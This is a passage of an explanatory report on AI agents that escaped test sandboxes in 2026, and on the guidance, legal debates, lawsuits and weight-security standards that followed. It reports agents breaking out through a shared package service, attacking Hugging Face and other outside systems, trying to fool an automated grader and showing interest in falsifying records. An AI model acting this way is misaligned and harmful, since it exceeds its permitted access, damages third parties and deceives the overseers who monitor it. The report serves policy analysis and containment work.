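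The standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued the US guidance on 16 October. NIST's part of the work belongs to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people would write AI.

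The ten voluntary practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, deal with "control incidents". In these incidents, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. The practices are mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents with reduced safeguards.

Much of the agencies' advice matches what the developers had decided. Agents should reach only an approved list of addresses, through a monitored gateway, and should run where possible on single-use infrastructure, which deals with the problem of keys left behind by earlier agents. The agencies also recommend red-teaming with AI, but only where an agent that goes beyond its task couldn't harm critical systems.

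Other recommendations go further. Operators should have a policy for shutting down runs when monitoring fails. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should verify that monitors, logs, approved-address lists and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk. OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests a day after rebuilding Artifactory, and agents soon got out again. A serious attempt to attack the new copy might have revealed an unknown flaw that a check of the existing controls could have missed.

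The Australian Signals Directorate followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and permissions, to issue short-lived credentials they can quickly revoke, and to rehearse emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. OpenAI's experiments showed that standing instructions can greatly reduce attacks, but they offer no protection if the model ignores them.

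The industry has been less specific. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, states broader aims in its *AI-Cyber Workstream*, such as a shared understanding of threats, evaluations and mitigations. AISI plans to work with developers on technical best practice that could later inform formal standards, but says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

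### The case for a complete air gap

Some security specialists think all these controls are a poor substitute for an air gap, which means the test machines have no network connection to the outside. Rafe Pilling, who directs threat intelligence at the security company Sophos's Counter Threat Unit, said such a model should be tested "completely air-gapped away from the internet", according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*.

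The argument is strong because an air gap removes the routes out, while a firewall only restricts them. An air gap leaves no approved-address list to get wrong and no package service to exploit, and an inspector can largely verify it by tracing cables. If OpenAI had run ExploitGym this way, its agents could not have reached Hugging Face even by taking over every machine in the test.

However, many tests need software from outside. Testers can copy packages in beforehand, but they have to guess which ones an agent will need. A wrong guess may make the task impossible, and impossible tasks led to much of the bad behaviour in July. An air gap would stop this behaviour from hurting outsiders, but the test results would still be unreliable. Testers therefore need to prepare sealed tests more carefully and check that each task can be solved with what is inside the environment.

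Realism is harder to preserve. Real attackers look things up, download tools and react to live systems, which is why AISI gave its agents internet access. A model that does badly in an isolated environment might do much better with internet access, and a developer who trusted the lower score could release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Stored copies of websites and simulated networks help, but they can't show how a model copes with live systems that change while it works.

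The model normally runs on large servers outside the sandbox, so a complete air gap has to enclose those servers as well. A developer can do this on its own premises, at considerable expense. An outside evaluator could do it only if the developer handed over a copy of the weights, which would give thieves another target. Anthropic's rule of a single connection to the model avoids the extra copy, but that connection still has to be defended.

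The air gap is therefore easiest to justify when a developer runs its own tests of its most capable models against self-contained targets. Many hacking tests have such targets. ExploitGym gives an agent a particular piece of software to attack, so its testers could in principle load everything in advance. Tests of how a model uses the live internet can't run behind an air gap, and whether they are justified depends on whether someone can stop the model in time. The policies adopted since July don't require a full air gap, but they are much closer to one than the old practice was. OpenAI still lets high-risk workloads use a cached service, Anthropic makes exceptions only when it expects to catch a model that strays, and the US agencies prefer a monitored gateway.

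This work slows research. In July OpenAI accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it repaired the flaws. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI reported significant costs and delays. These were due partly to the testing environment and partly to preparations for the greater abilities of its next model, Astra. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. During its security work in the spring, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

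Much of this comes from repairing systems that were too open, which only has to be done once. But preparing software in advance, approving exceptions and investigating false alarms will keep taking time, and a developer that skips these steps can move faster than one that doesn't. Delay can also harm safety. AISI's highest-risk hacking tests stopped for about two months, during which the British government had less independent evidence of what new models could do.

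## August to November 2026: whether the duties reach internal testing

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI rebuilt their testing environments before any court or regulator had decided whether the law required better ones. People arguing about the July attacks often merge three questions: whether the developers had to contain their models, whether they had to report the failures, and who must pay for the harm. Different texts govern each question. A company might have to report an attack that no reasonable sandbox would have stopped, or compensate the victim even if it broke no law on AI.

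### The research exemption

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers systemic risks from a model's development, offers the best European basis for a duty to contain tests. But the developer of an unreleased model can rely on two exclusions. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer places the model on the market or puts it into service, and the act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

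A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Selling access counts, even if the weights never leave the developer's servers. But supply normally involves two parties. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model behind most of the July attack, and the company never planned to release it, so the model seems to have had no customers.

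Recital 97 contains support for both sides. It exempts a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It then provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which seems to cancel the exemption for frontier developers. But the next sentence excludes models that a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market.

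The Commission's July 2025 guidelines build on this recital. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes most of the code for a company's products could meet that description even if it had no outside users. A hacking test is a harder case. It is arguably essential to a future product, because the developer can't responsibly sell the product without testing it, but that argument doesn't work for a research model that won't be sold.

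The condition about people's rights may matter more for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. If any of those rows concerned people in the EU, the test affected them directly. At Hugging Face, the only customer material the agents reached was solutions to hacking tests.

The guidelines show how the Commission intends to apply the act, but they don't bind the Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the act is final.

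### When a test reaches real systems

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions from the act. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that lawyers and lawmakers were unsure how this rule applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test.

Read literally, the act's provision on real-world testing probably doesn't apply. The act defines such testing as temporarily trying out an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect reliable data and check that the system meets the act's requirements. OpenAI was trying to keep its test inside a laboratory or simulation, and an accident outside it doesn't count as a test. AISI's exercise comes closer because the institute deliberately gave agents internet access, but AISI is a British public body and was not preparing a product for the EU market.

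The Commission's side has a better argument from purpose, and EU courts give purpose considerable weight. Lawmakers exempted research because it normally affects nobody outside the laboratory, but they did not exempt real-world tests, because those can hurt outsiders. A test that breaks into another company's servers can also hurt outsiders, whether or not anyone planned the break-in. Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that nobody can read the act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves a controlled environment.

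The act also contains duties that would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. A developer must notify the Commission soon after a model crosses the computing threshold, possibly during training, and must evaluate the model before first selling it. Developers can answer that these duties bind only companies that go on to sell the model. On that reading, an escape during testing could count against a developer once the model is on sale. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems in January, and Anthropic later sold the finished model.

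The duties would still not cover a model used only for research. Under the developer's reading, a company would therefore have fewer duties for its most dangerous model as long as it never sold that model, which is a strange result. But the text supports that reading fairly well, and a court may decide that only lawmakers can change the result.

### Three positions from Brussels

The Commission told MLex in September that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wanted the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible. He said lawmakers would have to update the act if the exemption covered models that break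 out of their tests.

In October a Commission official gave a different view, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. By December, people familiar with the Commission's plans had given a third view in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research despite the exemption.

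These positions have very different consequences for anyone designing a sandbox.

| Position | When the duties begin | What it means for containment |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use may be market placement (Commission, in MLex) | When the relevant internal use begins | The developer must secure the test from the start |
| The act applies after an escape that affects the EU market (official, in Punto Informatico) | At the escape | No duty to build a secure sandbox, only to deal with the consequences |
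| Poor risk assessment during research may be a violation (unnamed sources, in Bloomberg) | During research | The developer must work out beforehand how the model could get out |

The official's version is the easiest to explain to the public, but it is the hardest to defend as a basis for requiring containment, because a duty that starts when the sandbox fails comes too late to require a good one. The act also refers to placing a model on the market, and a model can affect the market without being supplied to anyone.

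Lagodinsky thinks the risk begins when a technology becomes available to its developer, not when the public can use it. That is a sensible account of the danger, but it is closer to a proposal to amend the act than an interpretation of it. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, went further and told MLex that the act is "not enough" to regulate frontier models, particularly on cybersecurity.

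### What GPT-5.6 Sol changes

Much of this argument depends on the models being unreleased, but some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The exemption applies only before a model reaches the market. If OpenAI had already supplied Sol to even a small group of European customers when the test ran, the exemption no longer covered tests of it.

The version under test still seems to count as the same model as the product, though OpenAI could object that it ran without the usual filters, standing instructions and reviewing model. Those safeguards are separate from the model's weights, so removing them does not create a new model. Even retraining might not create one, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its first large training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

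That rule could also bring the research model under the act. It was about the same size as Sol, and if OpenAI built both from the same initial training run, the Commission could treat the research model as another version of a model already on sale. If they came from different runs, the research model keeps its exemption. The AI Office could ask OpenAI whether the two share a run in a request for information.

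A duty to assess and mitigate risk applies before a test, when nobody knows which agents will misbehave. Sol's sandboxes depended on the same Artifactory service as the research model's, so a proper assessment for Sol alone should have examined that service. This is true even though OpenAI could say that Sol's agents would have done little by themselves. Roughly 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and only about 35 of them were running on Sol if the research model's 95% share of all the agents also holds for that group.

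Sol is therefore the Commission's safest case for avoiding the research exemption, though the violation may be smaller. The Commission would still have to show that there was a systemic risk and not just an ordinary accident. For each Anthropic incident, it would have to check whether the company was already selling that Claude model on the day of the run.

### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, received its enforcement powers on 2 August, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced. That was 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The duties in Article 55 had applied for a year by then, but the article on fines for model developers did not yet apply in July. EU law generally forbids authorities to impose a penalty that did not exist at the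 time of the conduct, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what happened that month. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after 2 August.

The AI Office began with requests for information. An overview of its powers on Mondaq, a site for law firms' commentary, dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer who represents model developers, so he is probably closer to the documents. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how customers use models. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

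The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients of binding requests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Virkkunen told the act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The AI Office evidently regards containment as relevant to compliance, although asking about it does not make it a legal duty.

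Journalists soon treated the two cases as a trial of how far the act reaches, starting with Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the subjects:

- how many incidents there had been, and where they had affected the EU;
- how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices;
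- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January at the latest. As of 6 December, it had not officially done so. A spokesperson quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, said that the Commission had only sent requests and was studying the answers. Proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

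If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer. Such a failure may be easier to prove, because it doesn't depend on whether the research exemption covers the test.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can do more than impose fines. Scannell told MLex that it cannot keep a model off the European market. The Mondaq overview says that it can restrict availability in serious cases. The act supports the overview, since Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and ignoring such a request is grounds for a fine. Scannell's point still holds in practice for the research model, because it was never on sale and OpenAI had stopped using it in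 July.

### Whether OpenAI had to report to the EU

A law can require developers to report a failure without requiring them to prevent it. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers to record serious incidents and possible corrective measures and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and has said that submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

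The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the act's definition of a serious incident, which requires that an AI system directly or indirectly cause one of four harms: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that the act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

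The July attack does not fit any of them neatly. Nobody died, and Hugging Face's service kept running. The agents forced the company to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which might be serious harm to property if a court counts the cost of repairing computers. They also took private code, but copying code does not obviously damage it.

The case is much simpler under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. Signatories promise a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that expressly includes cyberattacks. The deadline is two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. An intrusion that gave agents administrator-level access to several clusters is a serious breach by almost any standard. But the code can't widen the act's definition, so a company that hasn't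 signed could still dispute the duty to report.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the attack, but warns that the act may not cover future incidents. The research exemption could remove the duty here too, since a model outside the act creates no duty to report. Sol's involvement again supports the argument that the duty applied, as does the Commission official's view that the act starts to apply at the escape. That view makes more sense for reporting than for containment, because there is nothing to report until something has gone wrong.

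OpenAI acted as if the duty applied. Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and it published the next day, so it informed the Commission well within five days. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by 24 July and announced them on 30 July. The officials did not say when Anthropic had told them, so it is unclear whether it met a five-day deadline.

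Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had sent no formal report about two other incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. In the other, its agents turned a German-language website into a message board. Independent researchers, who made the RubyGems case public, said that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

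Euractiv inferred that OpenAI was reading "serious" narrowly. That reading is defensible for RubyGems even if the researchers are right, because a failed attempt does not lead to any of the four harms. But it denies the AI Office the information it most needs. The May incident came two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and a regulator that knew about it could have asked how OpenAI isolated its agents. In early September, before the RubyGems case became public, the Commission had already warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. OpenAI has since created an internal framework to speed up its reports.

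### Whether OpenAI had to report to California

Arnold and Llerena applied the state laws to the attack within days of its disclosure. Only California's SB 53 was in force in July.

| SB 53 category | July facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft or modification of, weights that results in death or injury | Nobody has reported access to weights, and nobody was hurt | No |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
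| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI did not know for days what its agents were doing, but nobody was hurt | No |
| Deception of the developer that subverts its controls or monitoring and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Unclear |

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet parts of the fourth definition but probably not all of it. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every available means to finish the task.

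Wijk and colleagues later supplied some of that evidence. The agents' efforts to fool the automated grader, and the interest some of them showed in falsifying records, make it much easier to argue that there was deception than it was in July. But the definition also requires that the deception subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got past OpenAI's network controls by exploiting a software flaw, which involves no obvious deception. They tried to deceive the grader, which measures results and does not restrict what the agents can do. California could answer that a grader checking for cheating is a form of monitoring, and that falsified records defeat monitoring of any kind.

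SB 53 excludes a model's deception of its developer if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. Arnold and Llerena thought this exclusion arguably did not apply, because OpenAI's evaluation was meant to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. OpenAI might reply that telling a model to hack invites it to get around barriers, but ExploitGym's tasks do not call for deceiving the developer.

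They saw the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, as the most difficult. They reasoned that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences, and that an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. This part of their analysis seems the easiest to resist, because the condition concerns the risk that an incident demonstrates, not the harm it does. Until July, people could argue about whether a model would attack a stranger's systems without being told to. They then knew that hundreds of agents had done it together, against a company whose files many others download. That makes an autonomous cyberattack on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic look more likely. OpenAI could fairly respond that its agents were seeking test material and made no attempt to spread further.

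A lawyer could defend either answer. Reporting would have been prudent, because California requires little more than the date and a short summary, and OpenAI had already published more than that.

Arnold and Llerena's deeper objection is that a developer has to provide information only once it already knows what that information would show. For example, counting from 20 July, the 15 days that SB 53 allows ended on 4 August, but Wijk and colleagues did not publish their findings about deception until 26 August, after OpenAI had given them six days on its premises.

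### Whether a developer broke its own framework

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, regardless of how much harm an incident did or whether it was reportable. No other duty in SB 53 could have required containment in July, but the statute lets developers decide what their frameworks promise.

The attorney general would therefore need to show that OpenAI broke a particular promise in its Preparedness Framework. The framework lists defence in depth and access management among its security practices. Many sandboxes relied on one package service with shared credentials, which is hard to reconcile with either practice. But the framework does not specify how many layers there must be or which attackers they must stop, and OpenAI did have network controls around its sandboxes. OpenAI could also argue that those promises are about protecting its models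 from theft. A court might well decide that OpenAI's security was poor without finding that the company broke a promise.

Similarly, Anthropic's reliance mainly on a single layer of protection would violate its Frontier Compliance Framework only if the framework committed the company to more for tests at outside firms.

A misleading statement is another possible violation. OpenAI called its sandbox "highly isolated" when it announced the attack, although the sandbox shared a service that had already failed several times. SB 53 protects statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, and staff who wrote an announcement within a day of discovering the attack could plausibly claim that protection.

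California sued OpenAI in November for unfair competition and public nuisance, with no separate claim under SB 53. The state may have preferred broader laws, but the choice is also consistent with the framework duty requiring little of a company that has made only limited commitments.

### Who is liable

A fine under the AI Act or SB 53 would not compensate Hugging Face. Compensation depends on other laws, under which it may not matter whether the model was on the market or the incident was reportable.

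On 29 September a public-interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group argued (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint relies on California's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else's to be accessed. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

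OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own. Since 1 January, California has barred that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill describes the rule in almost those words. A company can still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

The new rule does not satisfy the computer-crime statute's knowledge requirement. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the intrusion until a week after Hugging Face had stopped it. LASST can point to the warnings from May and June, but these mostly concerned attacks on OpenAI's own network. LASST could also argue that the agents' knowledge counts as OpenAI's, since Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical. Courts sometimes attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer. Extending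 this to software would be a large step, and it would make every developer answerable for whatever its models work out during a test.

According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, the suit also invokes California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. That requirement is a problem for LASST because the agents did not break into LASST. Hugging Face could show a loss much more easily, but it has been working with OpenAI since the attack.

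Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. The request cites Hugging Face, RubyGems and an Australian government website that held health information. If the court agreed, it would impose something close to a licensing rule, which neither SB 53 nor the AI Act contains.

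The obvious statute in English law is the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but according to an analysis on Mondaq, it probably would not apply. The offence requires a "person" who intends to gain unauthorised access, and English law does not treat an AI model as a person. The developer is a legal person, but its staff meant the agents to attack only the test targets. The analysis leaves open whether Hugging Face could sue for negligence, which would require proof that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI called the attack unprecedented, which helps its defence, but in the same statement it said that it expected such incidents to become more common. The next developer whose model escapes will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

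## August to December 2026: detailed control lists and the security developers have reached

A victim who proves that a harm was foreseeable must also show which precautions the developer should have taken. In July 2026, the most detailed public account of how to protect model weights was still RAND's 2024 description of its five security levels, which left much to the reader's judgment. That month *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, called for standards that would specify which controls satisfy each level and how a company can verify that it complies.

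*Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (RAND, 2026), published on 25 August, proposes 262 controls for RAND's middle security level, which covers protecting weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a company can introduce the controls step by step within six to twelve months. In 2024, RAND estimated that a short list of urgent measures would take about a year, roughly the same as its current estimate for the whole level.

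### The government catalogue behind the lists

RAND adapted its controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for federal computer systems. No organisation needs every control in the catalogue. Each starts from one of three NIST baselines, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, and adjusts it.

For comparison, ATO Pathways' *FedRAMP Rev 5 High Baseline* counts 410 controls that cloud companies must meet to handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. RAND's list is about two-thirds as long. The comparison is crude, because one control may require a login rule and another a building, but it suggests that SL3 is within reach of a large technology company.

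The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) had already pointed developers to the same catalogue, advising them to protect unreleased weights with the high-impact baseline or an approximate equivalent. NIST (2026) has been writing its own supplements for AI systems. Its January outline for one of them assumes only the moderate baseline, but that supplement is for predictive AI, a much less attractive target than a frontier model.

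Each control has a code. In AC-3(2), "AC" stands for the access control family, and "3(2)" means the second enhancement of the third control in that family. Many controls contain blanks that the organisation fills in. An overlay is a document that fills in these blanks for a particular kind of system.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed control list for RAND's highest security level. It quotes NIST's text for each control and adds its own settings, so a reader can see how a general control becomes a rule about model weights. A company aiming for a lower level could choose less strict settings for the same controls.

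**Two-person approval.** Under AC-3(2), two authorised people must approve certain commands, but the organisation decides which ones, so a company could satisfy the wording by naming a single harmless command. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues direct companies to focus on operations that involve the most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. At least one of the two people approving an operation on weights must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The company can enforce the rule by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. NIST also suggests rotating the pairs, which makes it harder for two employees to conspire.

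CM-7(5) requires the organisation to block every program not on an approved list and to review the list at intervals it chooses. At SL5 this applies to every machine with direct access to the weights. The company must test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs on those machines, and nobody may write and run code interactively on them. Researchers would find this painful, so Thiergart and colleagues allow more freedom on machines that can't read the weights.

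**Preventing exfiltration.** SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent unauthorised copying and to run exfiltration tests, in which it tries to get data out itself. The organisation decides how often to run these tests. The SL5 version adds a hardware-enforced limit on outgoing data, which still holds if an intruder controls the software undetected.

Thiergart and colleagues don't give a speed limit, but a rough calculation shows how low it would have to be. For copying two terabytes to take at least ten years, the limit would have to be about 51 kilobits per second (16 trillion bits over about 316 million seconds). At four bytes per token, the model could send out about 1,600 tokens per second in total. If a thief could compress the weights to a tenth of their size, the limit would have to fall to about 160 tokens per second, enough for only a few agents. Thiergart and colleagues therefore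 suggest removing the model's reasoning text and combining results before anything leaves. They acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs.

### What has to start years ahead

The SL5 Task Force, which published the standard in March 2026, is a non-profit project founded a year earlier. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. About a hundred people work on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers. It thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer among its contributors, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse everything in the standard.

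The standard contains 43 controls in ten families, far fewer than RAND's SL3 list, even though it targets a higher security level. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, and a company would need many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security baselines.

The design centres on a network with no outside connections, on which the company develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. Within this network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave occupies a single building. Enclaves may not connect directly to each other, so staff must move anything above the data limit on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, and list the problem as an open question.

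A network like this can't serve the public. They accept this limit because they expect the value of the most capable models to come increasingly from doing research inside the company.

**Buildings** need a long lead time because the standard borrows from the rules for rooms in which US intelligence staff handle highly classified material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, windowless barrier, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Shielding keeps radio signals in, because a skilled spy can learn something about a computation from the equipment's emissions. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power. Most of this would be very hard to add to a working data centre.

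**Chips** take even longer. The standard requires AI chips that can keep data secret from the computer they are installed in, verify every program they run and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers have to design these features in before production, so developers must ask for them years in advance. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the host computer's processor, and the security of commercial chips generally relies on attackers having no physical access to them.

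**Staff vetting** has five tiers. All employees complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and those in the top two tiers are also interviewed, along with their references. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. A company needs time to build a vetting department and vet enough people. It also lacks the government's access to intelligence files, so Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough. Privacy laws may limit how closely employers can monitor staff in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

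RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, argues that developers can already build SL5 facilities with proven technology if they use them only to run finished models. These facilities would be strictly partitioned and use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response. Training and research are harder to secure because people constantly change the code and need to see what is happening inside the model.

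### A model attacking from inside

Neither list was written mainly to contain a model. RAND says in its summary that the SL3 controls aim to protect the weights from criminals and insiders. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, but this version of their standard has no measures specific to that threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of it and plan to address it more directly later.

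They are partly right about the overlap. Under their design, a model's experiments run in confined environments with few privileges, away from the enclaves, when the model both writes and executes them. A model on this network could take over the service that supplies its software packages, as OpenAI's agents did in July, but it would still have no route to Hugging Face. The racks are shielded partly because an advanced model might be able to signal to the outside by varying its hardware's radio emissions.

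The protection has two large gaps. OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's research systems, and an air gap doesn't protect machines on the same side of it. The standard requires "limited privileges" for the confined environments but doesn't specify how to build those environments or who should monitor them. It also applies only to models that the company itself has designated as needing SL5 protection, and the research model behind most of the July attack might never have been designated. For testing environments, the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA remains much more useful than either set of controls.

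### The December ratings

On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three on RAND's scale. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report.

Accounts of the article do not identify who carried out the assessments or when. They also do not establish whether the assessors used RAND's 2024 benchmark or the new list of 262 controls. The choice matters because a company could do well against the older, looser benchmark and still fail dozens of the newer controls.

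One expert, Brianna Rosen, said on the record that both companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied their security practices, considers that level well below what a company needs against a state such as China.

A company rated at SL3 can probably keep out a criminal syndicate, while one rated just below it might not. A rating below SL3 does not mean that anyone has taken the weights, and Ynet noted that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

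The rating is plausible, because it matches the estimate *Closing the AI Security Gap* gave in the spring. According to that essay, Anthropic also had some controls from the level above, such as allowing only approved programs to run. Its limits on outgoing data came close to SL4, but Anthropic enforced them in its network, and SL4 requires hardware to enforce them. Because each level includes the requirements of all the levels below it, a company can have several SL4 controls and still miss SL3. The essay also lists lapses that suggest Anthropic's basic security was uneven. In March 2026, for example, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its Claude Code application.

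Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). It added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security.

Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that Protothema summarised. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which industry and government must cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, which a company at almost any security level could truthfully say.

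The report came in a week when concern about theft was already high. On 2 December the NSA had warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one. Someone who stole the right model might also gain the ability to break encryption. The control lists rely on encryption to protect stored weights and the links between buildings, so the discoveries could weaken those protections too.

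### What Anthropic delayed

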